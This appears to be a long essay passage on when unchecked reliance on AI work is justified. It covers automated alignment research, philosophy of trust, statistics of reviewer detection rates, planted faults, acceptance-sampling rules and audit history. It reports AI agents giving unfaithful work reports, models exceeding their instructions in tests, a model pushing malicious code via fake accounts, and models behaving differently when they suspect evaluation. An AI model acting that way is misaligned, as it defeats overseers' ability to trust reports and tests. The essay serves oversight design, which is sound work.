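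Greenblatt warns that deferring to AI systems in a rush would carry "huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be far better. But if developers cannot get more time, Greenblatt argues, deferring to systems just capable enough for the job is probably their best strategy. He also largely assumes that someone has dealt with scheming separately.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that even without scheming, the results could be badly misleading. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is safe to release. Nobody can directly measure whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it had the chance, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal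 about the risk. People's judgement on such questions is unreliable, and an AI trained on it will learn its flaws.

They give several reasons why the AI's mistakes may be harder to find than a human researcher's. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those the judges overlook. Some may be errors that no person would make and no reviewer would think to look for. AI systems can also produce far more research than people have time to read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

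Shared blind spots are also a danger when someone combines the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each offering evidence that the next system is not scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand. If the papers are independent and each halves the odds, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work, which still has a 10% chance of being false, and that they provide no evidence if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, some 50 times higher, even if the papers have no other flaw.

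Scientists usually recover from such errors because later experiments expose them. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether before they gave up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment research may not get a second chance, because an overconfident safety assessment could be exposed by the release of a dangerous system.

The objection from Bowkis and colleagues applies to both of the other proposals. Carlsmith wants to start with experiments that people can evaluate, but what an experiment implies about a more powerful system is often a conceptual question. Greenblatt's basin depends on each generation finding its predecessor's mistakes, which is less likely if both learned from similar data and share the same misconceptions. Still, Bowkis and colleagues describe how AI research could go wrong in this way and do not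 measure how often it does. Human researchers share biases too, so AI research should be compared with what they could achieve in the same time. Carlsmith also expects companies to work hard on evaluation, because the difficulty of evaluating AI work holds back other profitable uses of AI.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two tests that could give better evidence of how often a method of review catches mistakes on hard questions. One is to give AI systems research problems that people solved only after the models' training data ended, so that researchers have solutions the models were not trained on. The other is to have non-experts use AI to assess work that experts can grade. People would still have to judge how far success on solved problems carries over to unsolved ones.

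## When reliance without checking is justified

Forbidding reliance on unchecked work would rule out most of science as well as most uses of AI. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups searched more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 events and picked out the 47 they needed. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a given number in the paper. Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and anyone who tried would have finished long after better methods had made the result obsolete.

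A physicist who uses a colleague's number has good reasons to believe that the colleague has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig thinks much of what people know has this structure. The physicist's reasons are facts about the colleague, such as their training and the time they spent on the measurements. These facts are not evidence for the number itself, because learning that the colleague has evidence does not strengthen the case for the number. Hardwig still considers the belief rational. If it were not, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each of them could check a smaller share of its knowledge. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

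A chain of reliance has to end with someone who has evidence that the work is sound. Suppose a manager relies on a reviewer's approval, the reviewer relies on an agent's report that the refund code works, and the agent never ran the code. The manager and the reviewer each have some reason to rely on what they were told, but nobody has evidence that refunds work. A reviewer can sometimes discover this without being able to judge the work. For example, a reviewer who can't follow an agent's mathematics can still see from the log whether the agent ran the test it reported.

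### Whether a report deserves belief by default

In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig called this kind of trust "at least partially blind". In *Experts* (2001), Goldman quotes the phrase and asks how blind such trust has to be. Philosophers who study testimony, the claims people accept from others, disagree. Tyler Burge, Richard Foley and C. A. J. Coady give hearers a default right to believe what they are told unless they have a reason for doubt. Goldman thinks they hold this view partly because nobody seems to have enough personal experience to establish that people in general are reliable. Elizabeth Fricker rejects the default and requires hearers to have positive reasons for believing the particular speaker.

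On the default view, a reviewer may believe an agent's statement that all tests pass until something counts against it. Fricker holds that the reviewer first needs grounds for thinking this agent is reliable about this kind of claim.

The two views differ less in practice, because a default right is easily lost. In one of Goldman's examples, a driver rests in a parked car with closed eyes and hears someone describe the passing traffic. The driver may well be entitled to believe the descriptions, but not after seeing that the speaker is blindfolded. Reviewers of AI work can lose their default right in a similar way. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the work reports they examined. Most individual claims may still have been accurate, but a reviewer who knows the figure has a reason not to accept a whole report by default. On either view, that reviewer needs a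 positive reason to rely on it.

It is also doubtful that the default right covers AI output. Burge's principle might seem to cover a generated report, since it applies to anything intelligible that someone presents as true and he does not rest it on experience. Other grounds for the right apply less well to AI. Goldman points out that Foley bases it partly on other people's similarity to oneself. Goldman also suggests that children may learn from experience that speakers usually know what they are talking about, because a child can see that an adult who mentions the cat is looking at the cat. But that experience is of people. An agent can write "I ran the tests" whether or not it ran them, and its reader has not spent a childhood observing how often such reports are true.

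Trusting colleagues by default also has a social benefit that trusting an AI agent lacks. A colleague may resent having every statement checked, and the team may work worse as a result, whereas checking an agent's statements takes time but causes no resentment.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice cannot judge. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to give them, signs of interest or bias, and track records. A reviewer is in the novice's position when they have no time to read a change or cannot understand it.

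A novice who understands an expert's premises and sees that they support the conclusion has a direct reason to accept it. A reviewer who follows an agent's argument this closely is in effect checking the work. A novice who cannot follow the arguments can still judge two experts indirectly, by how they perform in a debate. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, even if the novice cannot tell whether the answers are right. Goldman treats quick, smooth answers as a much weaker sign, because well-coached witnesses can give them too. Such answers from a language model are almost no evidence of knowledge, since it can produce them for nearly any objection, including those that have no good answer. A model's arguments are useful mainly when they contain something the reviewer can test, such as an input that should make the old code fail and the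 new code pass.

Agreement among experts counts only if they could have disagreed. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru. He shows this with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. Applied to code review, the weight of a second reviewer's approval, once the first has approved, is

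P(second approves | first approved, change is sound) ÷ P(second approves | first approved, change is faulty)

If the second reviewer approves 90% of the sound changes that the first approved and 90% of the faulty ones, the ratio of these rates is 1 and the second approval is no evidence that the change is sound. If it approves only 30% of the faulty ones, the ratio is 3 and its approval triples the odds that the change is sound.

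The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume that experts' opinions are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are often influenced by the same third parties. The case for assuming independence is weaker still for AI models, because even models from different companies tend to share mistakes. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general. One possible exception is when followers chose their guru by looking at results, because the number of followers is then some evidence about the guru. Similarly, an agent's popularity is some evidence of its quality if its customers check the work, but not if they chose it because everyone else had.

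Appraisals and credentials remain more useful. A reviewer who cannot test a model thoroughly can use the findings of someone who has. However, an outsider can learn less from a model's credential than from a person's, partly because the vendor may have replaced the model since its last evaluation. People also have a fair idea of what else a qualified doctor can do, but a model that does well on programming puzzles may do badly at moving a database. An appraisal is therefore good evidence only if the appraiser tested the same version on similar work. The reviewer also needs a reason to believe the appraiser. Hardwig observes that people who check one expert by asking another have refined their dependence on experts but still depend on them.

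Evidence of bias is often the easiest kind of evidence for a novice to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI vendor has a similar interest in good results, so a reviewer has reason to discount its favourable claims and take its unfavourable ones more seriously. An AI agent has no financial interest of its own, but its training may have rewarded confident reports.

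Whether reliance is justified also depends on the interests of whoever uses the system. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts people's risk of illness. If a health insurer uses it to raise premiums, a customer may be justified in distrusting it even if independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer profits from overestimating the risk. According to Hardwig, such suspicions are among the few rational grounds a lay person has for refusing to defer to an expert. They matter less between experts, who can test one another's arguments. Likewise, a reviewer with the time and skill to test a system's code has less need to know who profits from the system.

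Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about experts, but it is unclear how novices who cannot answer a field's questions can tell how often an expert has answered them correctly. His solution is that novices can later check some claims they could not check when the expert made them. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to look up and see. Similarly, people who could not have repaired their air conditioning can tell that it works again. An expert who keeps getting such answers right, when there are far too many possibilities to guess, must know something the novice does not.

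AI systems can earn a track record that justifies relying on them without checking where their failures become obvious, but a long run without complaints is little evidence that they have no hidden faults, such as security weaknesses. The number of successes needed is a statistical question, but no number is enough if nobody would have noticed the failures.

Goldman treats an expert's proven track record as evidence for trusting the people that expert trained, since they probably have similar knowledge and methods. Treating a model's record as evidence for trusting its next version is riskier, because the vendor may have trained the new version differently. The old version's record is therefore a poor reason to stop checking the new one, though it is a reason to try it.

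### Trust that depends on the system's quality

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a public talk, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the untrustworthy. People who sell or regulate AI often say that they want the public to trust it more, but O'Neill says that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life". The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. Trusting only the trustworthy requires judging whether others are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, according to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her research.

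On this view, a form of oversight is valuable only if it can give people a reason to withhold trust as well as to give it. Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* makes the same point about auditors, who should support trust only by showing who deserves it and who does not. A review process that approves everything may reassure the public, but it would reassure them just as much if the work under review were bad.

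*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines when a person's trust in a system is warranted. It uses the word "contract" for what the person trusts the system to do. Someone may trust a word processor with a short letter but expect it to crash on a long report. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, and a person's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes that trust.

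Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. A company with a large budget can afford both a good model and a good interface, so the two often go together. But if the interface causes the trust, the user would trust the model just as much after it got worse, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. A reviewer who approves an excellent agent's work because the summaries are tidy has the right amount of trust by luck.

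Jacovi and Miller describe two ways a system's quality can cause trust. People can understand how the system reasons and find that it matches their idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. Or they can judge it by its behaviour, as when a doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses. Trust based on behaviour is trust in an evaluation. It is warranted only if the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use, and if a good score means the system can keep the contract. For example, Anthropic tested its permission classifier on its own employees' work, so the results are informative for customers who work in a similar way.

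A system with a low average score can still be useful if its user knows where it does well. Jacovi and Miller compare two models that are each right half the time on yes-or-no questions. One errs at random, while the other does well on some kinds of case and badly on others, and an explanation shows the user which are which. The user can rely on the second model for the cases it handles well. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that an agent is good at page layouts and bad at time zones can better decide which changes to check than one who knows only that 95% of the agent's changes are sound.

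To find out how much of a person's trust is warranted, Jacovi and Miller propose measuring the trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring the trust again. A software company could have a weaker model write some of its code changes, with a safeguard to keep them from going live. If reviewers approve these changes as often as the usual model's, their approvals depend little on the model's quality. The summaries of the changes would have to look the same for both models, or reviewers might respond to the writing instead of the code.

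Jacovi and Miller's formal definition of warranted trust requires only that some change in the system's ability would change the person's trust. Almost everyone's trust passes that test, because even a reviewer who reads nothing would stop trusting an agent whose programs never started. It is more useful to know how much worse the agent could become before the reviewer noticed. Technical knowledge does not guarantee that a reviewer would notice a small decline. Jacovi and Miller cite an experiment in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust, and they say that methods for detecting such trust are underdeveloped.

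Good reasons can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust can be justified even when the trusted party does not deserve it. A reviewer who relied on a careful outside audit, and later learned that the vendor had deceived the auditors, made no mistake in reasoning. The causal definition still counts that trust as unwarranted, which helps show that the audit needs repair rather than the reviewer's diligence.

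### The objection that machines cannot be trusted

Some philosophers think it is a category mistake to speak of trusting a machine. As Paaßen and colleagues explain, these philosophers think that genuine trust leaves a person open to betrayal, an idea they trace to Annette Baier. A car that will not start does not betray its owner the way a friend does by breaking a promise, which damages the friendship as well as whatever the promise was about. On this view, people can only rely on a machine, which means acting on the probability that it will work.

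Jacovi and Miller reply that people attribute intentions to AI systems, so their attitude goes beyond reliance. People may have that attitude, but this does not show that it is appropriate, since someone who shouts at a printer also attributes intentions to it. A better reply is that sociologists of trust never limited the word to relationships between persons. Luhmann, for example, wrote of trust in money, which does not involve expecting loyalty from it.

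If the objection is right, reviewers still need mostly the same evidence, including how often the agent is wrong, at which tasks, and whether anyone would notice. Loi (2022) draws on an account of "trust as anti-monitoring", which links the case for believing an AI trustworthy to the need to monitor it during use. Whichever term they use, reviewers deciding whether to stop reading must judge whether the agent still needs monitoring.

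The objection does weaken any default right to believe what an agent reports. We are justified in believing a stranger partly because the stranger vouches for the claim and can be blamed if it is false. That reason is missing for an agent that cannot make or break a commitment, so we are justified in believing its reports only as far as evidence shows they tend to be accurate, as with a thermometer's readings.

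It also matters for responsibility. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, argue that calling a technical object trustworthy can hide the duties of the people and institutions behind it. They propose describing trust in AI as trust in the relationships it mediates, including those with its developers and with lawmakers. Saying "the AI let us down" leaves out the vendor who promised to report a fault and then concealed it, or the colleague who signed for a change they never opened. These people can betray a reviewer in the full sense, even if the agent cannot.

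Jacovi and Miller accept part of this. If someone trusts a model because they trust its developer, Jacovi and Miller count that as trust between people and say their definition of warrant does not apply to it.

### How the bad news would arrive

Reviewers can apply the causal idea to themselves without an experiment by asking whether they would rely on the system less if it became worse, and how they would find out. Suppose a vendor replaces a coding agent's model overnight, and the new version introduces twice as many faults. Its summaries are as tidy as before, and the tests it writes for its own code still pass.

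If a coding agent gets worse, a reviewer who approves its changes based on the summary and the tests will carry on as usual. Their reliance was unwarranted even when the agent was better. A second reviewer closely reads a few randomly chosen changes each week and will eventually find more faults than before. How soon depends on how many changes they read and how rare the faults are. A third reads no code, but the company traces every failure after release to the change that caused it and tells the person who approved that change. This reviewer's reliance may be warranted for faults that customers notice, but it is not warranted for a security weakness that no customer would notice.

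A system's own reports are a weak way to learn that it has become less reliable. An agent that has become worse at programming may also have become worse at reporting its failures, or may report its work as confidently as before. A vendor's announcement is a better source if the vendor tests each version and has a record of publishing unwelcome results. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) describes ways of restraining excessive trust, such as showing people examples of a system's failures, its past performance, or a warning when an error is likely. These measures inform reviewers who would not have looked for the information themselves.

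The news must also change what somebody does. A reviewer whose trust has become confidence, in Luhmann's sense, may hear about the extra faults and approve the next change anyway. A manager may see the same figures and leave the daily target unchanged. In both cases the reliance fails the test because it does not respond to good information.

People must also learn of problems in time to limit the damage. Learning within a minute that an agent has deleted the customer database doesn't help if there is no backup, while taking a month to learn that an agent has been misspelling a word on a help page does almost no harm. Relying on unchecked work is easiest to justify when people would learn of a decline and act on it before the damage exceeded what they had agreed to risk.

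## What a record of approvals can prove

A team that has approved 1,000 of a coding agent's changes without finding a fault has evidence that the agent is reliable only if its reviewers would have found faults had there been any. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of approvals and the share of faults the reviewers catch.

### How a clean record limits the fault rate

If p is the agent's fault rate and d is the reviewers' detection rate, reviewers catch a fault in a share p × d of all changes, and the chance that they catch none in N changes is

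(1 − p × d)^N

The higher the fault rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any fault rate that would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the fault rate of about

3 ÷ (N × d)

The 3 is the number of faults reviewers would catch on average if the fault rate were exactly at the bound. In that case, they would catch none about 5% of the time. The agent's true fault rate may be far below the bound, but the record alone cannot show that.

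| Detection rate (d) | Upper bound on the fault rate after 1,000 approvals with no fault found |
|---|---|
| 1 (reviewers catch everything) | 0.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 6% |
| 0 (reviewers catch nothing) | None |

A detection rate of 0.05 is plausible, since Anthropic's testers refused the planted dangerous command about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. If the detection rate is zero, the log would look the same whether none or all of the changes were faulty.

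When reviewers stop checking, further approvals add no evidence that the changes are sound. Suppose a team reads its first 1,000 changes with a detection rate of 0.6, then approves the next 9,000 without reading them. Its log now contains 10,000 approvals and no faults. A manager who assumes the team read every change equally well would put the upper bound on the fault rate at 0.05%. The correct bound is still 0.5%, because the team read only the first 1,000 changes.

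A single bound can also hide large differences between kinds of work. If only 20 of 1,000 carefully read changes touched the payment code, the upper bound for that code is about a quarter, not 0.5%. The detection rate also varies by type of fault. If reviewers catch 80% of broken page layouts but 5% of security weaknesses, the same 1,000 approvals can give an upper bound of about 0.4% for broken layouts and 6% for security weaknesses.

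Customers find faults too. If they would have complained about a crash by now, their silence is also evidence, and d should include the chance that one of them would have noticed. A year of use without complaints can therefore be good evidence that a program rarely crashes, even if nobody read its code. It is much weaker evidence about last week's changes, which customers have hardly used.

A record with a few caught faults can be more reassuring than a spotless one. If reviewers with a detection rate of 0.6 catch 12 faults in 1,000 changes, the best estimate is that there were 20 and that eight got through. The company can plan around that estimate, whereas a spotless record from reviewers whose detection rate nobody has measured puts no limit on how many faults they could have missed.

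### Planting known faults

The most direct way to measure the detection rate, d, is to plant faults and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 50, the estimate of d is 0.6, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. A cautious team would use the low end, which raises the bound for 1,000 clean approvals from 0.5% to 0.65%. Planting 200 faults and catching 120 would narrow the interval to 53% to 67%.

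Airports have done this for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that new scanners from the US aviation regulator would show baggage screeners fictional images of items such as guns at random and record their responses. The technique, called threat image projection, is now also common at airports outside the US. The scanner adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it, so the test does not let a real bag through unchecked.

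Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined how many such tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They used about 1.2 million tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years at one European airport, which added a false threat to 2.9% of bags. For most of the period, about 100 tests per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but decisions with consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining, needed more. In the last six months, even a rough comparison took 189 tests per screener, because most screeners now scored close to the maximum.

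Buser and colleagues also compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the false images also did better in the covert tests, so the image results are a useful measure of performance. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the images. The researchers warn that a screener who catches 90% of the false images should not be expected to catch 90% of real items.

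One likely reason is that some of the images are too easy. Screeners in an earlier study judged about a third of them unrealistic. The airport also drew on libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of them a year, so screeners may have come to recognise some. Their scores rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity.

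A software company that plants faults would face similar problems. If one engineer writes 50 faults in an afternoon, reviewers may learn that engineer's habits. The planted faults should resemble those the agent makes, including misunderstandings of the task that leave the code tidy and the tests passing. They should also arrive at different times of day. In a newsletter, the Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) described a study in which screeners with a high workload caught fewer false threats after only ten minutes. Planting faults only on quiet mornings would therefore make the detection rate look too high.

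Planting faults can also raise the detection rate it is meant to measure, because people miss a smaller share of faults when faults are more common. This makes planting useful as training, which is partly why airports show screeners false threats. But a detection rate measured during such a programme is weak evidence of how well the same people reviewed before it began, so a company cannot use faults planted this month to vouch for last year's approvals. Buser and colleagues also note that screeners who meet threats only as false images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no false threat. They recommend that airports keep using covert tests too.

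Anthropic's planted command is the clearest recent example of this method applied to human reviewers in AI oversight. Developers can test AI reviewers on real past faults. *False positive identification rate* (Paf, 2026), a reader's comment on the technology news site LWN, describes one such test. The developers of Sashiko, an AI system that reviews software patches, ran it on patches that people had accepted and later had to fix. Sashiko caught about half of the bugs. Human reviewers had missed all of them, so the test measured what the AI could add to human review.

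Old faults are more realistic than invented ones, but they include only those that somebody eventually found. A reviewer could do well on them and still be poor at finding faults that stay hidden for years. If the fixes are public, the AI's training data may also have included some of them.

### Random deep checks

A company can test its reviewers by planting faults in the changes they review. To test the agent, it can pick finished changes at random and have someone examine them far more closely than usual, for example by rebuilding the software, writing new tests and comparing the agent's report with its log.

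The number of deep checks needed depends on how rare the faults are. If one change in 1,000 is faulty, a company needs about 3,000 checks that never miss a fault to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the checks catch only 60% of faults, it needs about 5,000. At 20 minutes each, 5,000 checks would occupy ten full-time reviewers for about a month, and deep checks would probably take longer than 20 minutes.

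A smaller programme can still detect a large change in quality. Suppose a company deep-checks 20 changes a week and catches 90% of the faults in them. If 5% of changes are faulty, it would find about nine faults in ten weeks. If a new version of the model doubled that rate, the company would find about 18 in the same period, an increase that chance alone would seldom produce. But the expected number of faults found in a single week would rise only from 0.9 to 1.8, so the company might need a month or two to be confident that the rate had changed.

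Deep checks of approved work can also give an estimate of the ordinary reviewers' detection rate without planting any faults. Suppose reviewers find faults in 30 of 1,000 changes and approve the other 970. A deep check of 100 approved changes finds two more faults, which suggests that about 19 got through in all. The reviewers would then have caught about 30 of 49 faults, or 61%. Because this estimate rests on just two faults, the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 85%.

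These estimates work only if the changes to be checked are selected at random. Reviewers who pick the changes that worry them will find more faults per hour, which is a good reason to do it, but their results will not show how common faults are in the rest. A company can do both if it keeps the two sets of results separate. It can also check a larger share of the payment code than of the help pages, as long as it calculates a fault rate for each.

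People can check something in depth only if they have the materials to do it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 24 automated research systems had made public. The developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

### Why sampling cannot rule out rare disasters

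These methods work well for ordinary faults, which are common enough to turn up in a sample. They cannot establish that an agent will never do something disastrous. If an agent would destroy essential data once in a million actions, a company would need about three million perfect checks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 20 minutes each, those checks would take a million hours, or more than 500 years for one person working full-time. An agent that takes ten million actions a year would cause about ten such disasters a year.

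Manufacturers ran into this limit long ago. The US Department of Defense standard *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (MIL-STD-105E, 1989) gives sampling plans for defect rates of 0.01% or higher and warns that they do not suit products with only a few defects per million.

Rare disasters may also depend on rare conditions. An agent might handle thousands of routine changes safely and fail the first time it has to restore a database from a damaged backup. A random sample of routine work would contain no such case, however large it was. A company needs another safeguard against faults it cannot tolerate even once, and it might deny the agent access to the live database. A sample with no faults can then support relying on the agent for the rest of its work.

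### Written rules for checking less

Manufacturers have also long reduced inspection for suppliers that prove reliable. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a random sample from each batch of goods and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the number of defects in the sample. The buyer first chooses an acceptable quality level, which is the highest average share of defective goods it considers satisfactory over a series of batches.

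A sample from one batch gives limited protection. For an acceptable level of 0.1%, the smallest sample in the 1989 standard is 125 items. Even if the buyer rejects every batch whose sample contains a defect, a batch with ten times the acceptable share of defects would pass about 28% of the time (0.99^125). The buyer gets more protection from watching a series of batches and inspecting more strictly when the results get worse. The standard sets out when to do so. Inspection starts at the normal level and changes under these rules:

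| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | The buyer rejects two batches out of five or fewer in a row. |
| Tightened to normal | The buyer accepts five batches in a row. |
| Normal to reduced | The buyer has accepted at least the last ten batches, their samples contained few enough defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection seems desirable. |
| Reduced to normal | The buyer rejects one batch, a sample gives a borderline result, production becomes irregular, or other conditions call for it. |
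| Tightened to none | The buyer rejects a total of five batches under tightened inspection. Acceptance stops until the supplier corrects the problem, then resumes under tightened inspection. |

The rules make it harder to reduce inspection than to restore it. A buyer may inspect less only if all four conditions hold, including that someone has judged the reduction desirable, but must return to normal inspection after any one bad sign, even if nobody wants to. A reviewer who gradually stops reading code also moves from checking to trust, but without first seeing ten good batches, deciding to check less, or having a rule for when to start checking again.

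The civilian equivalent is ISO 2859-1, from the International Organization for Standardization. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts nearly the same rules, except that a running score of at least 30 makes reduced inspection possible. In the latest edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), switching is meant to protect the buyer automatically if quality falls and to let the buyer save money if quality stays good. The edition also adds a procedure that lets buyers inspect randomly chosen batches and skip the rest, once both the producer and the product have qualified.

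Another US military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, includes a method for goods that arrive one at a time, as an agent's changes do. At first, inspectors examine every item. After a set number in a row without a defect, they may examine only a preset fraction. They go back to examining every item if they find a defect, production stops for more than three working days, the design changes, or production conditions become unstable.

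A software company could adopt this method almost unchanged. Suppose it requires 100 clean changes in a row before reviewers may read only one in ten, and the reviewers catch 60% of faults. An agent with a fault rate of 0.5% would pass its first 100 changes with no fault caught about 74% of the time, while one with a fault rate of 5% would do so about 5% of the time. The agent would have to qualify again whenever the vendor changed the model, because a new model counts as a new production process. Similarly, a good record with page layouts would not reduce the checks on database changes.

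Code changes differ from manufactured parts in ways that weaken the guarantee. The Department of Defense asks for batches of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions, but two database changes may have little in common. Rejection also has less effect. According to ISO, refusing batches puts "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer to keep quality up, but an AI vendor with millions of users may never learn that one customer has gone back to reading every change.

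The greater danger is that these rules depend only on the defects that inspectors find. If inspectors become careless, they find fewer defects, so the recorded results improve and the rules allow them to inspect even less. Suppose reviewers sample 20 changes from each batch, reject the batch if they find any fault, and need ten accepted batches in a row to qualify for reduced checking. The agent's fault rate is 5%, which is far too high. Reviewers who catch 60% of faults would accept the first ten batches about 0.2% of the time. Reviewers who catch only 5% of faults would accept all ten, and so qualify for reduced checking, about 61% of the time.

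A company that adopts such rules should therefore make reduced checking depend on the reviewers' performance too. It could require them to catch, say, at least half of the planted faults, and restore full checking if they fall below that. The reviewers would still need enough time to meet this standard, or failing it would only show that they are overloaded.

### When the system can tell that it is under test

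All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same whether or not anyone checks it. That assumption is safe for bolts, but an AI system may notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently.

The UK government's AI Security Institute encountered this problem in October 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated tasks to see whether AI models would go beyond what their instructions allowed. Anthropic's newer models did so less often than an earlier one, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports, and the improvement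 could partly reflect both training and suspicion of being tested.

More tests of the same kind would not settle the question. A million clean tests would show that the fault rate in tests is very low, but the rate in ordinary use could still be higher. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take actions it would avoid in the real world.

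*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same way in and out of tests. The post draws on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour. In 43% of the test records, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the report gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, so readers cannot correct the test results for the difference.

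Random deep checks are less vulnerable to this problem than staged tests. If people draw the sample from ordinary work after the agent has finished it, the agent cannot know which changes they will examine. It could still behave differently where checks are less likely, so the sample has to cover those places too. That is impossible where the agent's actions leave no record to sample.

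## Three older cases of checking replaced by trust

Accountants, aviation regulators and criminal courts replaced checking with trust before coding agents existed. They had good reasons, and the new arrangements worked for long enough to seem normal. When these arrangements failed, courts, legislatures and public inquiries obtained internal records that outsiders rarely see, so we can trace what people stopped checking and when.

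### Company audit

In the mid-nineteenth century, the auditor of a small British company could compare every entry in its books with a receipt or an invoice, but nobody could do that for a large bank. In an 1895 judgment about the failed London and General Bank, Lord Justice Lindley said that business people instead picked a few cases haphazardly and, if those were right, assumed that similar ones were too. He thought this was enough where nothing looked suspicious. A year later, in the Kingston Cotton Mill case, one judge called an auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and the Court of Appeal excused auditors who had relied on a manager's false certificates of the mill's stock.

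Auditors in the United States also commonly took a client's word for how much stock it held. In 1938, the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. Its auditors had examined the paperwork for goods supposedly in warehouses but had not visited the warehouses. The profession soon required auditors to attend stock counts and to ask a client's customers directly what they owed.

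Auditors still had no time to check most transactions, so they came to rely on the client's internal controls. If one employee orders goods, a second pays for them and a third compares the payments with the bank statement, a thief needs accomplices. From 1948, American standards told auditors to study these controls and use the results to decide how much testing to do. The profession later put the reasoning into a formula:

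audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that the accounts would contain a serious error if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls miss such an error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it. Suppose an auditor will accept a 5% risk of approving accounts with a serious error, and sets inherent risk at 100% to be safe. Without controls, the auditor needs tests that miss only 5% of errors. If the auditor believes that the controls catch 80% of errors, tests that miss 25% are enough (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). But if the controls are documented but never carried out, the risk is 25% instead of 5%.

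The British accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that auditors had come to check systems of control instead of what those systems were meant to control. He called this "the control of control" and thought it had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor might confirm that a hospital has a procedure for reviewing patients' care, and that staff have signed the forms, without judging the care. Organisations learn to produce the records that auditors look for, which may reveal little about the work. It is hard to observe how much assurance an audit provides, so after a scandal people tend to blame the particular auditor and demand more auditing.

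Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer of the American energy company Enron, ran partnerships that did business with Enron. The board allowed this on condition that other executives reviewed the deals. In February 2002, a committee of directors led by William Powers reported that these controls were too weak and that executives had not applied them properly. The partnerships had helped Enron report profits it had not made and hide losses.

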